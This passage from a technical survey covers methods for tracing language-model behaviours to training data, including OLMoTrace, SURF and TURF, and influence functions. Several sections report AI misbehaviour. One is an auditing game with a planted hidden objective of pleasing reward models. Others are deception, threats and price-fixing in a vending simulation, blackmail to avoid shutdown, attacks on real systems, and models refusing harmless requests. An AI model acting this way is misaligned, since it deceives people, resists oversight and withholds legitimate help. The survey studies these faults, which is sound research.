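Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if that feature didn't cause people's choices. A correlation that is misleading about people's reasons can therefore still help identify what a model might wrongly learn. In all the pairs where sustainability was irrelevant, people's choices fit both "answer the question" and "avoid sustainability". A reward model that learned the second rule would give a lower score to a good answer about insulating a house.

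Nobody has tested whether this happens, but it would be easy to check with rewritten pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. The analyst could take answers to questions about clothes and about home insulation, write each one with and without sustainability advice, and have people and the reward model judge each pair. If people preferred the advice only for insulation and the model rejected it for both topics, the model would have learned the wrong rule.

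### Bunka's topic filter

De Dampierre and colleagues used topics to decide which preference pairs to train on. In their dataset of 12,000 pairs, GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a LLaMA model wrote every rejected one. The labels therefore record which model wrote each response, much as they do in the Olmo 3 pairs, which came from a large and a small model.

They thought a model would learn faster from the subjects that set GPT-4's answers apart. So they kept only the prompts in the 13 of GPT-4's 30 topics that had no match among LLaMA's topics, which left about 2,000 pairs.

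The weakness of this procedure is that it separates the paired answers. Both models answered the same prompts, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have covered subjects that LLaMA did not. Hugging Face's *TopicNeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B*, the description of the filtered model, lists 13 topics, including wildlife ecology, with terms such as "birds", "prey" and "nest", and film criticism, with "plot" and "reviewer". A LLaMA answer to a question about birds would presumably mention birds too.

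A likelier explanation is that k-means divided the prompts into topics differently on the two sides. The topic sizes support this. The 13 topics that the team kept averaged about 150 prompts each, and the other 17 averaged nearly 600. A small topic on one side can easily be part of a larger one on the other.

The filtered model nevertheless scored higher than the comparison models on every benchmark the team reports except GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The comparison models were the starting model without preference training and NeuralHermes, which the team describes as trained on the full dataset.

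Hugging Face's *NeuralHermes 2.5 Mistral 7B* lists the same training settings as the page for the filtered model: 200 steps of 16 pairs each, or 3,200 pairs per model. NeuralHermes was therefore trained on only about a quarter of the 12,000 pairs, while the filtered model went through its 2,000 pairs about 1.6 times. The comparison is actually between 2,000 selected pairs with some repetition and 3,200 unselected pairs without any.

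The gains from the unfiltered training were also small to begin with, as the starting model's scores in Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results* show:

| Benchmark | Starting model | NeuralHermes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 64.9 | 66.6 | +1.6 |
| HellaSwag | 84.2 | 84.9 | +0.7 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 63.3 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.2 | 54.9 | +2.7 |
| Winogrande | 78.1 | 78.3 | +0.2 |
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 61.3 | +35.3 |

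Except on GSM8K, preference training changed scores by less than three points. Retraining with a different random seed might change some of these scores as much as the filter did. The filtered model may have done worse on GSM8K because the filter removed the mathematics, since none of the 13 topics is mainly about it. De Dampierre and colleagues suggest that the model did worse because it had processed less data, but both models processed the same number of pairs.

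The team reports no model trained on a random subset of the same size, so the result does not show that choosing pairs by topic helped. Any 2,000 pairs might have done as well, and repeating some of them might also have helped. The filtered model's page makes the more modest claim that the model does "as well as similar models" with far less data, but even that overstates the reduction.

The missing test would take little computing time, because training the filtered model took less than half an hour on one graphics processor. The team could draw 19 random subsets of 2,000 pairs, train a model on each for 200 steps and compare their average scores with the filtered model's. If topics made no difference, the filtered model would have a one-in-20 chance of scoring highest.

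## Tracing an observed behaviour back to the data

To trace a behaviour, an analyst starts with something a trained model does and searches the training data for examples that match it. Many investigations begin this way because users notice an odd reply long before anyone has read the data behind it.

### Matching a model's words with OLMoTrace

The most literal way to trace a model's output is to search its training data for the same words. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this in real time for three of Ai2's OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the tool's index covers every stage of training and contains 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens. More than 99 per cent of those tokens come from pretraining, and only 1.6 billion come from the fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement-learning data combined.

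OLMoTrace first finds every span of the reply that occurs word for word in the training data. A span may not run past the end of a sentence or line, or lie inside a longer matching span. The index is a suffix array, like the one in infini-gram, and a single lookup finds the longest match from any starting point. Suppose the whole corpus is "aabaca" and the model writes "abacb". In the array's sorted list of suffixes, "abacb" would fall between "abaca" and "aca", and no other entry can share a longer opening with it than these neighbours do. It shares its first four letters with "abaca", so the longest match is "abac". The program does the same from each later letter and discards "bac", "ac" and "c", because they lie inside "abac".

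Many matches are common phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only one span for every 20 tokens of the reply, or about 23 for a typical reply of 458 tokens. It multiplies the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data and keeps the spans with the lowest products. For example, a span of two tokens that each make up one in 100,000 tokens of the data has a product of 10⁻¹⁰, so it takes priority over a span of four tokens that each make up one in 100, which has a product of 10⁻⁸. Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the longest spans, but the documents they retrieved this way were less relevant.

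The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each span and ranks them by the distinctive words they share with the prompt and the whole reply. Finding the spans and documents takes about 4.5 seconds. GPT-4o gave the top-ranked document an average relevance score of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3, so even that document is often only partly relevant.

In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose four things from ten. The line that calculates the answer, 210, appeared word for word in its post-training data. The model could have learned the calculation there, but the match doesn't prove that it did, because other documents explain the same formula, and a model that has learned the formula can work out 210 without having seen that line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating matching documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence that it is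 true. Influence functions, which estimate how much an example affected a model, come closer to measuring cause, but the team considers them too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

The lack of a match is also weak evidence. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that occur in many programs. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a more flexible method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

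Verbatim matches may also fall outside the part of a reply that needs explaining. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applies OLMoTrace to OLMo 2's answers to moral questions. Of the tokens that matched the training data, 86 per cent were in the model's intermediate reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in the decision. A decision is presumably only a few words long, so its share was bound to be small. Still, the source of a phrase in the reasoning reveals little about why the model condemned an act. Habits such as refusing or contradicting users can be expressed in any wording, so tracing them requires comparing texts by meaning.

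### How SURF finds failures

When a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, "Is 5+8=13?", it replies, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the model rejects most small sums in this form. The main exceptions are sums whose first number is equal to the second or twice as large. They also tried about 60 versions of one question, 20 times each. Haiku always said no to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" and never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?". They found no clear pattern in which wordings caused the fault.

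They attribute faults like this to the way developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour. One chunk might teach the model to correct users' mistakes. Its prompts will also share incidental features, such as a format or a turn of phrase, and the model may learn to correct anyone who uses them.

To look for such faults, they built SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures), which needs no access to a model's weights or data. The analyst describes a fault, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF also needs a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian", which the team extracted from Tülu 3's fine-tuning prompts with a language model. In each round, SURF draws combinations of up to five attributes and has a language model write roughly 360 prompts to fit them. It sends these prompts to the model under test, and a judge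 model scores the replies from 0 to 100, counting anything above 70 as an unambiguous fault.

SURF saves the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by the total score of the saved prompts that have it. Suppose two saved prompts score 90 and 80, both ask for a yes-or-no answer, and only the second mentions history. The yes-or-no attribute gets a weight of 170 and history gets 80, so the next round draws the yes-or-no attribute about twice as often as history. The scores usually level off within 5 to 15 rounds. The team typically runs 15 searches in parallel because each tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

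The table gives the share of the 75 prompts from each search that produced the fault:

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a correct user | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Needless code | Needless mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
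| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

These figures measure how much a determined search can find, not how often ordinary users run into the faults. Tülu 3 has the highest figure in three of the five columns, perhaps partly because the attributes came from its own training prompts.

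Some of the failures are serious. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as a riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine function for a website, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. When the team reworded the top prompts from nine searches, the failures became only slightly rarer. They became much rarer when the Claude models also received Anthropic's published system prompts, the long instructions that describe how Claude should behave.

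### How TURF matches a failure to the data

Murray and colleagues could not trace Haiku's fault because Anthropic does not publish the model's training data. They instead studied Tülu 3, which has public fine-tuning data and many similar faults, and built a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features).

Before tracing a behaviour, TURF uses a language model to write ten short descriptions of every prompt in the dataset and ten of every response. It then embeds the descriptions and groups those of the prompts into 25,000 clusters, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" count as the same feature. The team had tried embedding whole prompts, but this mixed subject and style.

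Tracing then takes four steps:

1. One judge model describes the faulty reply without knowing what is wrong with it. A second judge, which does know, picks the descriptions most responsible for the fault.
2. For each of these, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training responses.
3. It looks up the prompts that go with those responses and counts how many fall into each cluster.
4. It compares these counts with the features of the faulty prompt. The feature with the highest count is the suspected trigger.

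SURF found that Tülu 3 sometimes writes unwanted code when a prompt uses formal words. TURF's suspected trigger was "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary", with 831 hits out of 1,000. A word count supported this, since "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the training data, 85 per cent of them in one coding dataset.

The number of hits can be misleading, because TURF does not adjust it for how common a feature is. A feature shared by 600 of every 1,000 training prompts would get about 600 hits for any fault. A chi-squared score, like the one Bunka uses to name clusters, would correct for this. A low count can also be strong evidence. Tülu 3 sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models, and the trigger TURF found, a question about who created a model, got 212 hits, but only 220 of the dataset's 940,000 prompts teach Tülu 3 about its own identity.

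Some faults could be traced to the data without TURF. Tülu 3 refuses ordinary questions about the iPhone 13, and a keyword search found several training examples of refusals to give technical details of that phone. In other cases, the data were bad. One training prompt asks how to get a child interested in reading, and the answer is a short story. For some simple questions, about 8 per cent of Tülu 3's answers are now stories.

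Such habits can also distort benchmark scores. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23 per cent of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics data. About 65 per cent of the answers in that dataset use sympy, a code library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run code, so it has to invent sympy's output. When the team added LaTeX to test questions without changing their meaning, Tülu 3 used sympy 50 per cent more often and its accuracy fell.

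They also rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which ask for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 per cent shorter and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent. Qwen2, a model with different training data, answered the rewritten questions at about the same length and accuracy as the originals, so it is unlikely that the rewritten questions were just harder.

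### Removing or balancing the suspected examples

TURF finds correlations, so Murray and colleagues changed the suspected examples and retrained the model to test whether the data had caused a fault.

Tülu 3's training data include CoCoNot, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users. In around 250 of them, the user asks when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same format. If a user asks when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replies that he did not invent it.

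The team trained models with different numbers of these corrections and of new examples in which the claim was true and the model simply answered. Removing corrections and adding true claims each made models reject true claims less often. All the models still rejected more than 90 per cent of false claims, so they kept the ability the corrections were supposed to teach. Leaving out the rest of CoCoNot also made models reject fewer true claims, apparently because its general lessons in pushing back had added to the effect of the 250 examples.

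A second test, by Murray and colleagues, settled where the phrase "I hope it is correct" comes from, which Jiang and colleagues had not tested by retraining. In the training data, the phrase follows 93 per cent of the prompts in a particular two-part format, more than 100,000 in all. When Murray and colleagues removed it from the answers and retrained the model, the model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When they trained on a mixture of answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the proportions.

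The team concludes from results like these that many surprising behaviours are "reflections of structure present in the training data" that developers did not notice. The evidence for this is good for Tülu 3, but it is harder to say how many behaviours have this origin, because the paper presents successful cases without counting the faults that TURF failed to explain.

The study traced faults in only one family of open models, and only with single questions, without earlier conversation. This second limit matters because almost any preceding exchange made Tülu 3 less likely to reject true claims, even one made up of examples of that fault. The team also traced behaviour only to fine-tuning data and did not repeat the later stages of training in its retraining tests. After those stages, Tülu 3's habits generally persisted, but some had become stronger and others weaker, and the team could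 not predict which. Murray and colleagues suspect that the preference pairs would explain some of the shifts. Comparing chosen and rejected responses, as Movva and colleagues did, could test this.

Haiku's arithmetic remains unexplained. In its instructions to SURF's judge, the team mentions a suspicion that developers overtrain models to resist false claims and conspiracy theories. CoCoNot's effect on Tülu 3 makes this plausible, but only someone with access to Haiku's training data could check it.

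### An auditing game with a planted cause

Researchers can test investigators more strictly by planting a cause themselves. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. They first trained it on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to act on most of these biases. The model also acted on others that it knew only from the documents.

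Four teams, who knew none of this, investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, probing conversations and searches of the training data, where they found the synthetic documents about the biases. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

People often cite this result as a reason for wanting access to training data, but the fourth team also lacked the weights, so the game can't separate the value of the data from the value of the weights. The data were also unusually revealing, because the documents described the biases in plain language and a team that found a few of these documents had most of the answer. No document in Tülu 3's data describes a habit of rejecting true claims about inventors, so an analyst has to infer it from 250 answers that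 are each correct.

### The business training of Claude Opus 4.7

Developers can trace behaviour in ways outsiders can't, but they seldom publish enough for others to check the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an example from Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. Opus 4.7 had made a lot of money in the simulation, partly by deceiving others. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7's training had included material on business skills and on resisting hostile agents, and that this "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". Anthropic therefore left that training out of Opus 4.8.

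Anthropic gives very little evidence for this link. It says it monitors how different training environments affect a model's behaviour, but in this passage it does not explain how it discovered the link. It does not mention comparing models trained with and without the business training, or give a rate of dishonesty for either.

What outsiders can compare is the two finished models. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the company reports that it found none of the earlier models' lies about refunds or threats to cut off a competitor's supplies. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often. It was also much worse at business:

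| | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, maximum effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |

Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers and accepted prices about twice as high. Anthropic attributes its poorer results to weaker negotiation and greater vulnerability to scams. Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning also contributed to the low balance at maximum effort, because it made the model condense its memory more often and so forget more.

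These results fit Anthropic's claim about the business training. But the two models probably differ in other ways that could have contributed. The direct test would be to retrain Opus 4.7 without the business material and change nothing else. Anthropic does not say whether it has done this.

Outsiders can't tell whether later models support Anthropic's explanation without knowing what business training those models received. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier, more deceptive models. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 then set a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing bids from suppliers and breaking agreements.

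If the explanation is correct, removing the training to fix the behaviour also removed material that had taught Opus 4.7 to resist fraud. The CoCoNot tests suggest that developers could instead keep the useful examples and add others that show where the behaviour should stop. Anthropic says that it is working on training that improves business skills without encouraging dishonesty.

### Other cases from developers

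OpenAI published more of its evidence about a less serious fault, in which its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this mainly to ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Its responses therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

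OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without these words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward for sounding nerdy was higher on average for replies that contained them. The habit also spread to replies without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It explains that developers can reinforce the habit by reusing a model's replies as training examples.

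An analyst who searched only the fine-tuning data would have found goblins in it but missed the reward that encouraged them. OpenAI removed that reward and filtered the data, but GPT‑5.5 had already started training and still showed the behaviour. The case is well supported, but the account includes no retraining test comparing models trained with and without the reward.

Sometimes developers can trace a behaviour only to a stage of training. Earlier Claude models had blackmailed fictional engineers in experiments to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* examines whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or had failed to remove a tendency from pretraining. When Anthropic ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, the rate of such behaviour fell slightly and then levelled off, so the company concluded that pretraining was largely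 responsible. This suggests which stage to investigate but does not identify the documents responsible.

Even full access to the training data may not be enough to trace a behaviour to its origin. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems while explaining away evidence that they were real. Anthropic examined the model's training for the source of this biased reasoning but could not identify a single root cause.

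## Establishing which data caused a behaviour

A set of training examples caused a behaviour if the model would have behaved differently without it. To measure the effect, an analyst chooses a measurement m, such as the share of true claims that a model rejects. The analyst then trains one model on the full dataset D and another on D without the suspected set S, and subtracts:

effect of S = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without S)

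If a model trained on all the data rejects 60 per cent of true claims and a model trained without a subset S rejects 20 per cent, the effect of S is 40 percentage points. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) defines influence this way for single examples and extends the definition to groups. The definition does not depend on resemblance, so a text can match a model's reply word for word and have no effect on it.

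### Removing one example, removing a group and adding weight

Suppose a fine-tuning dataset has two copies of a record that teaches the model to end letters with "Yours in haste", and one copy is enough for the model to learn the habit:

| Training data | Letters ending "Yours in haste" |
|---|---|
| Both copies | 80% |
| First copy only | 80% |
| Second copy only | 80% |
| Neither copy | 0% |
| Both copies, each counted twice | 80% |

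When two copies of a record each teach a model the same habit, the habit disappears only if both are removed. An analyst who tested one record at a time, or who gave the copies extra weight, would conclude that neither mattered. Such cases are common because real datasets contain many duplicates.

The effect of a group is usually estimated by adding up the effects of its members. Here that gives 0 when the true effect is 80 points. If the dataset starts with neither copy, adding either one raises the share by 80 points, so the same method predicts an impossible increase of 160 points for both. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by adding a term for every pair of examples in the group. On six combinations of small models and datasets, its estimates matched the results of retraining without the group substantially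 better than simple sums did.

They also prove that, in a simple classifier, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label but reinforce each other if their labels differ, because together they show where the boundary lies. This fits the Tülu 3 tests, in which true claims in the same format as the corrections helped teach the model when not to object.

Removing training examples and giving them more weight can lead to different conclusions about which ones matter, even without duplicates. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues used a small image classifier where they could calculate the effects exactly. The ranking of examples by the effect of removal differed from the ranking by the effect of added weight. Rankings based on a single training step had almost nothing in common with rankings based on training the model to its new optimum. The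 ranking also changed with the measure of behaviour, for example when they replaced the model's loss on an answer (which is higher when the model gives that answer a lower probability) with its raw score. Two methods can therefore disagree about which data mattered without either being wrong, because they measure different effects.

### How influence functions work

Testing every record in Tülu 3's fine-tuning set by removal would take about 940,000 training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics of the 1970s, instead estimate the effect of removing an example z from a single trained model:

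effect of z ≈ −(1/n) · ∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

Here n is the number of training examples and θ is the model's parameters. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The gradient ∇ℓ(z, θ) lists how the loss on z would change if each parameter increased slightly. The Hessian, H, is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss over the whole dataset curves as the parameters change. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a shift of the parameters, which is larger in directions that the data constrain weakly. Multiplying by ∇m(θ) then converts that shift into a change in the measured behaviour.

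A minimal example is a model with one parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 6 by minimising the average of ½(θ − z)². The best θ is their mean, 3. For z = 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1. If the measurement is θ itself, the estimated effect of the 6 is −(1/3) × (−3) = 1. The true effect is 1.5, because removing the 6 lowers the mean from 3 to 1.5. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes a tiny change, and removing the 6 removes a third of the data. With thousands of numbers, the two values would be almost equal.

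For a language model, the main obstacle is the matrix H. As Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) explain in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, storing it takes memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters, and inverting it takes time proportional to the cube. A model with seven billion parameters would need a matrix of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ numbers. Researchers therefore use approximations. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and represents its part of the matrix as a product of two much smaller ones. LiSSA avoids building the matrix and approaches the answer in small steps, often thousands of them. The crudest approximation leaves H out and compares the gradients directly.

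Even a good approximation requires computing a gradient for every training document. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to rank 100,000 documents for one prompt to a model with one billion parameters. At that rate, ranking the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches in seconds would take more than three and a half years. Researchers can compress each gradient and store it for later questions, but the stored gradients for C4 and a model with eight billion parameters took up 87 terabytes.

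The standard derivation also assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the parameters, which is rarely true of language models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the formula a better justification by relating it to unrolled differentiation, a more exact method that follows an example's effect through every training step. They prove that, under certain conditions, the results of unrolled differentiation approach those of influence functions as training continues. In their small regression experiment, the correlation between the two reached about 90 per cent late in training.

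### Influential texts that look irrelevant

Fact tracing tries to find the training texts that led a model to state a particular fact. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), an early test, found that an influence method did worse than BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. But the test counted a text as correct if it stated the fact, whether or not it had influenced the model.

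Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, measured a passage's influence on the model separately from whether it states the fact. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on C4 and retrieved ten passages for each of 5,415 facts. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and checked how much the probability of the right answer rose. To measure how well a method found passages that state the fact, they used the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if such a passage always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

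| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| TrackStar, their influence method | 0.338 | 2.11% |

BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding a source for the fact, but TrackStar was better at finding text that changed the model. In a related test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences already known to state the fact had less effect than those TrackStar chose. However, an extra step at the end of training measures the effect of adding a passage, which could differ from the effect of leaving it out from the start.

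Some of the influential passages suggest how the model arrives at its answers. When it had to name the country where the Munich Symphony Orchestra originated, the most influential passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it had to name a Dutch writer's native language, the most influential passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Other passages seem to be noise, such as an advertisement for a gaming podcast that ranked as influential for a question about Cadillac. As models grew and trained for longer, the influential passages more often stated the fact the question asked for.

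Word matching can fail too. In an example from *FASTTRACK* (2024), a claim said that a company's network reached more than 100 million visitors a month, and BM25 retrieved a text that put the number at 95 million. Anders and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of BM25's top 100 documents were also among the 100 with the highest estimated influence. That is well above the 0.1 per cent expected by chance, but an analyst who read only BM25's list would still miss most of the documents in the influence list.

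The difference is greatest for reasoning. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking the whole pretraining corpus by its influence on one question would have taken about as much compute as pretraining, so they ranked a sample of five million documents. For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55 per cent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero.

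The influential documents for mathematics usually showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, the same documents tended to be influential whatever the numbers were, and many gave the formula or a short program to calculate the slope. The sample did contain some of the missing answers, since the researchers found intermediate steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions in documents outside the top 500. These findings make it less likely that OLMo got its 210 from the training text in which OLMoTrace found the same line. But Ruis and colleagues ignored fine-tuning and examined only a small part of the corpus, so they can't rule out that the models relied on rare documents outside the sample.

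### Testing the estimates against retraining

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so the fairest way to test it is to retrain. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern, or about certain facts, and trained models with and without those sentences. They then checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly for the cases that only the full model got right.

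| What they removed | Example | Share of the top ten that were removed sentences, best method |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Words that need a negative | "I'm not playing anymore" | Up to 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain corpus | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Warsaw is the capital of Poland | 26% |

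Many of the other grammatical sentences were relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" offers some support for "The boy hurt himself". With facts from Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. BM25 found the reflexives perfectly, so a plain search is sometimes the better tool even for establishing which data caused a behaviour.

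The retraining also showed that a model can still get facts right after its training data has been filtered to remove them. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one, but the retrained model lost only 261 of those facts. Some sentences probably escaped the filter, and the model may have guessed some of the remaining answers from related facts, since it only had to rank a list of candidates.

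Influence functions have done much worse in some other tests. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed a few harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. When the models gave harmful answers, at most 3.5 per cent of the ten training examples that classical influence functions ranked as most influential were harmful. The figure was more than 99 per cent for a method that compares the models' internal states and the gradients of those states. But that method measures similarity and does not estimate the result of retraining. It may do well here because the planted examples resemble one another and the test questions, and an analyst studying an unexplained behaviour can't count on that resemblance.

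Technical details also greatly affect the results. When Chang and colleagues compared gradients without first scaling them to the same magnitude, long irrelevant passages ranked highest and the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.252 to 0.003.

The choice of measurement may also be a weakness. Most studies use the model's loss on one particular answer, which has wording and subject matter unrelated to the behaviour of interest. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss with m = v · a(x) and keeps the rest of the formula the same. Here a(x) is the model's internal state on a test prompt, and v is a direction in that state that represents a trait such as malice.

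One test of Concept Influence used Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on four datasets. Half of each dataset was ordinary, and the other half had faults such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. A language model then graded the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. In every case, removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence and retraining lowered the score, and lowered it more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. Training only on the most influential 10 to 20 per cent could make a model worse than training on everything; with the insecure code, the score rose about tenfold from roughly 1.

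In one test, the model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence pointed to data about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. Concept Influence is therefore more useful when an analyst can name the trait and find a direction for it. It takes as long as an ordinary influence function, around 20 minutes for 1,000 examples. A shortcut that only measures how strongly each example activates the direction takes 57 seconds, but it sometimes failed completely on a dataset of incorrect mathematics solutions, which have no obvious connection with malice.

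### Causes outside the dataset

Every effect described so far depends on the model that receives the data. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on the ordinary examples alone, Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.53 per cent of the test prompts, Qwen2.5 to 1.27 per cent and Llama 3 to 11.4 per cent. Since this data contained no planted examples, the difference must come largely from the starting models. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from unrelated-looking data only if it shares a starting point with the model that wrote the data.

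The order of training examples also matters, because later training can reduce an example's effect. In unrolled differentiation, each later step multiplies the remaining effect by about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate (the size of each training step) and h is the curvature of the loss in the relevant direction. If ηh is 0.01, an example seen 100 steps before the end keeps 37 per cent of its initial effect, and one seen 1,000 steps before the end keeps almost none. Effects last much longer in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

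Methods that estimate an example's influence by following the training run have to reproduce the run's settings, including its optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model's parameters. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that these methods assumed a simpler optimiser than the one developers now generally use. They corrected this assumption and compared the estimates with the actual effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For a Llama model with one billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at a low learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at a learning rate twelve times higher.

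Training also involves chance, because the random seed usually determines the order of the data and, for a model trained from scratch, the initial parameters. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore treat each trained model as one draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing data changes that distribution. In a small experiment, removing the example with the largest effect on the distribution as a whole barely changed the average prediction but made the results vary far more from run to run. A different example had the largest effect on the average.

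Suppose every training run on a dataset produces a language model that refuses half of all medical questions. Without one part of the data, half the runs produce a model that refuses all such questions and half produce a model that refuses none. The average refusal rate is 50 per cent in both cases, so the original definition of an effect, applied to averages, gives zero. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the results have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is 50 percentage points. The change in distribution matters to a developer who trains only one final model, because that model's refusal rate could be far from the average.

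Researchers have long complained that influence functions are bad at predicting the effect of removing a single example. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that removing one example from a large dataset changes so little that the effect is hidden by variation between random seeds. Small effects take many training runs to detect. If a behaviour varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and removing some data lowers it by 3 points on average, about 14 runs with the data and 14 without are needed before the difference is twice its standard error. For an effect of 0.3 points, about 1,400 of each are needed.

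Reinforcement learning makes removal itself hard to define, because the model writes the answers it learns from. In the basic algorithm, the update for an answer y to a prompt x is proportional to

(r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

where r is the answer's score and b is the average score for that prompt, so only answers that score above average become more probable. Developers can save all these answers and search them later, but they can't delete one answer and keep the rest as they were, because the model that wrote the later answers had already learned from it.

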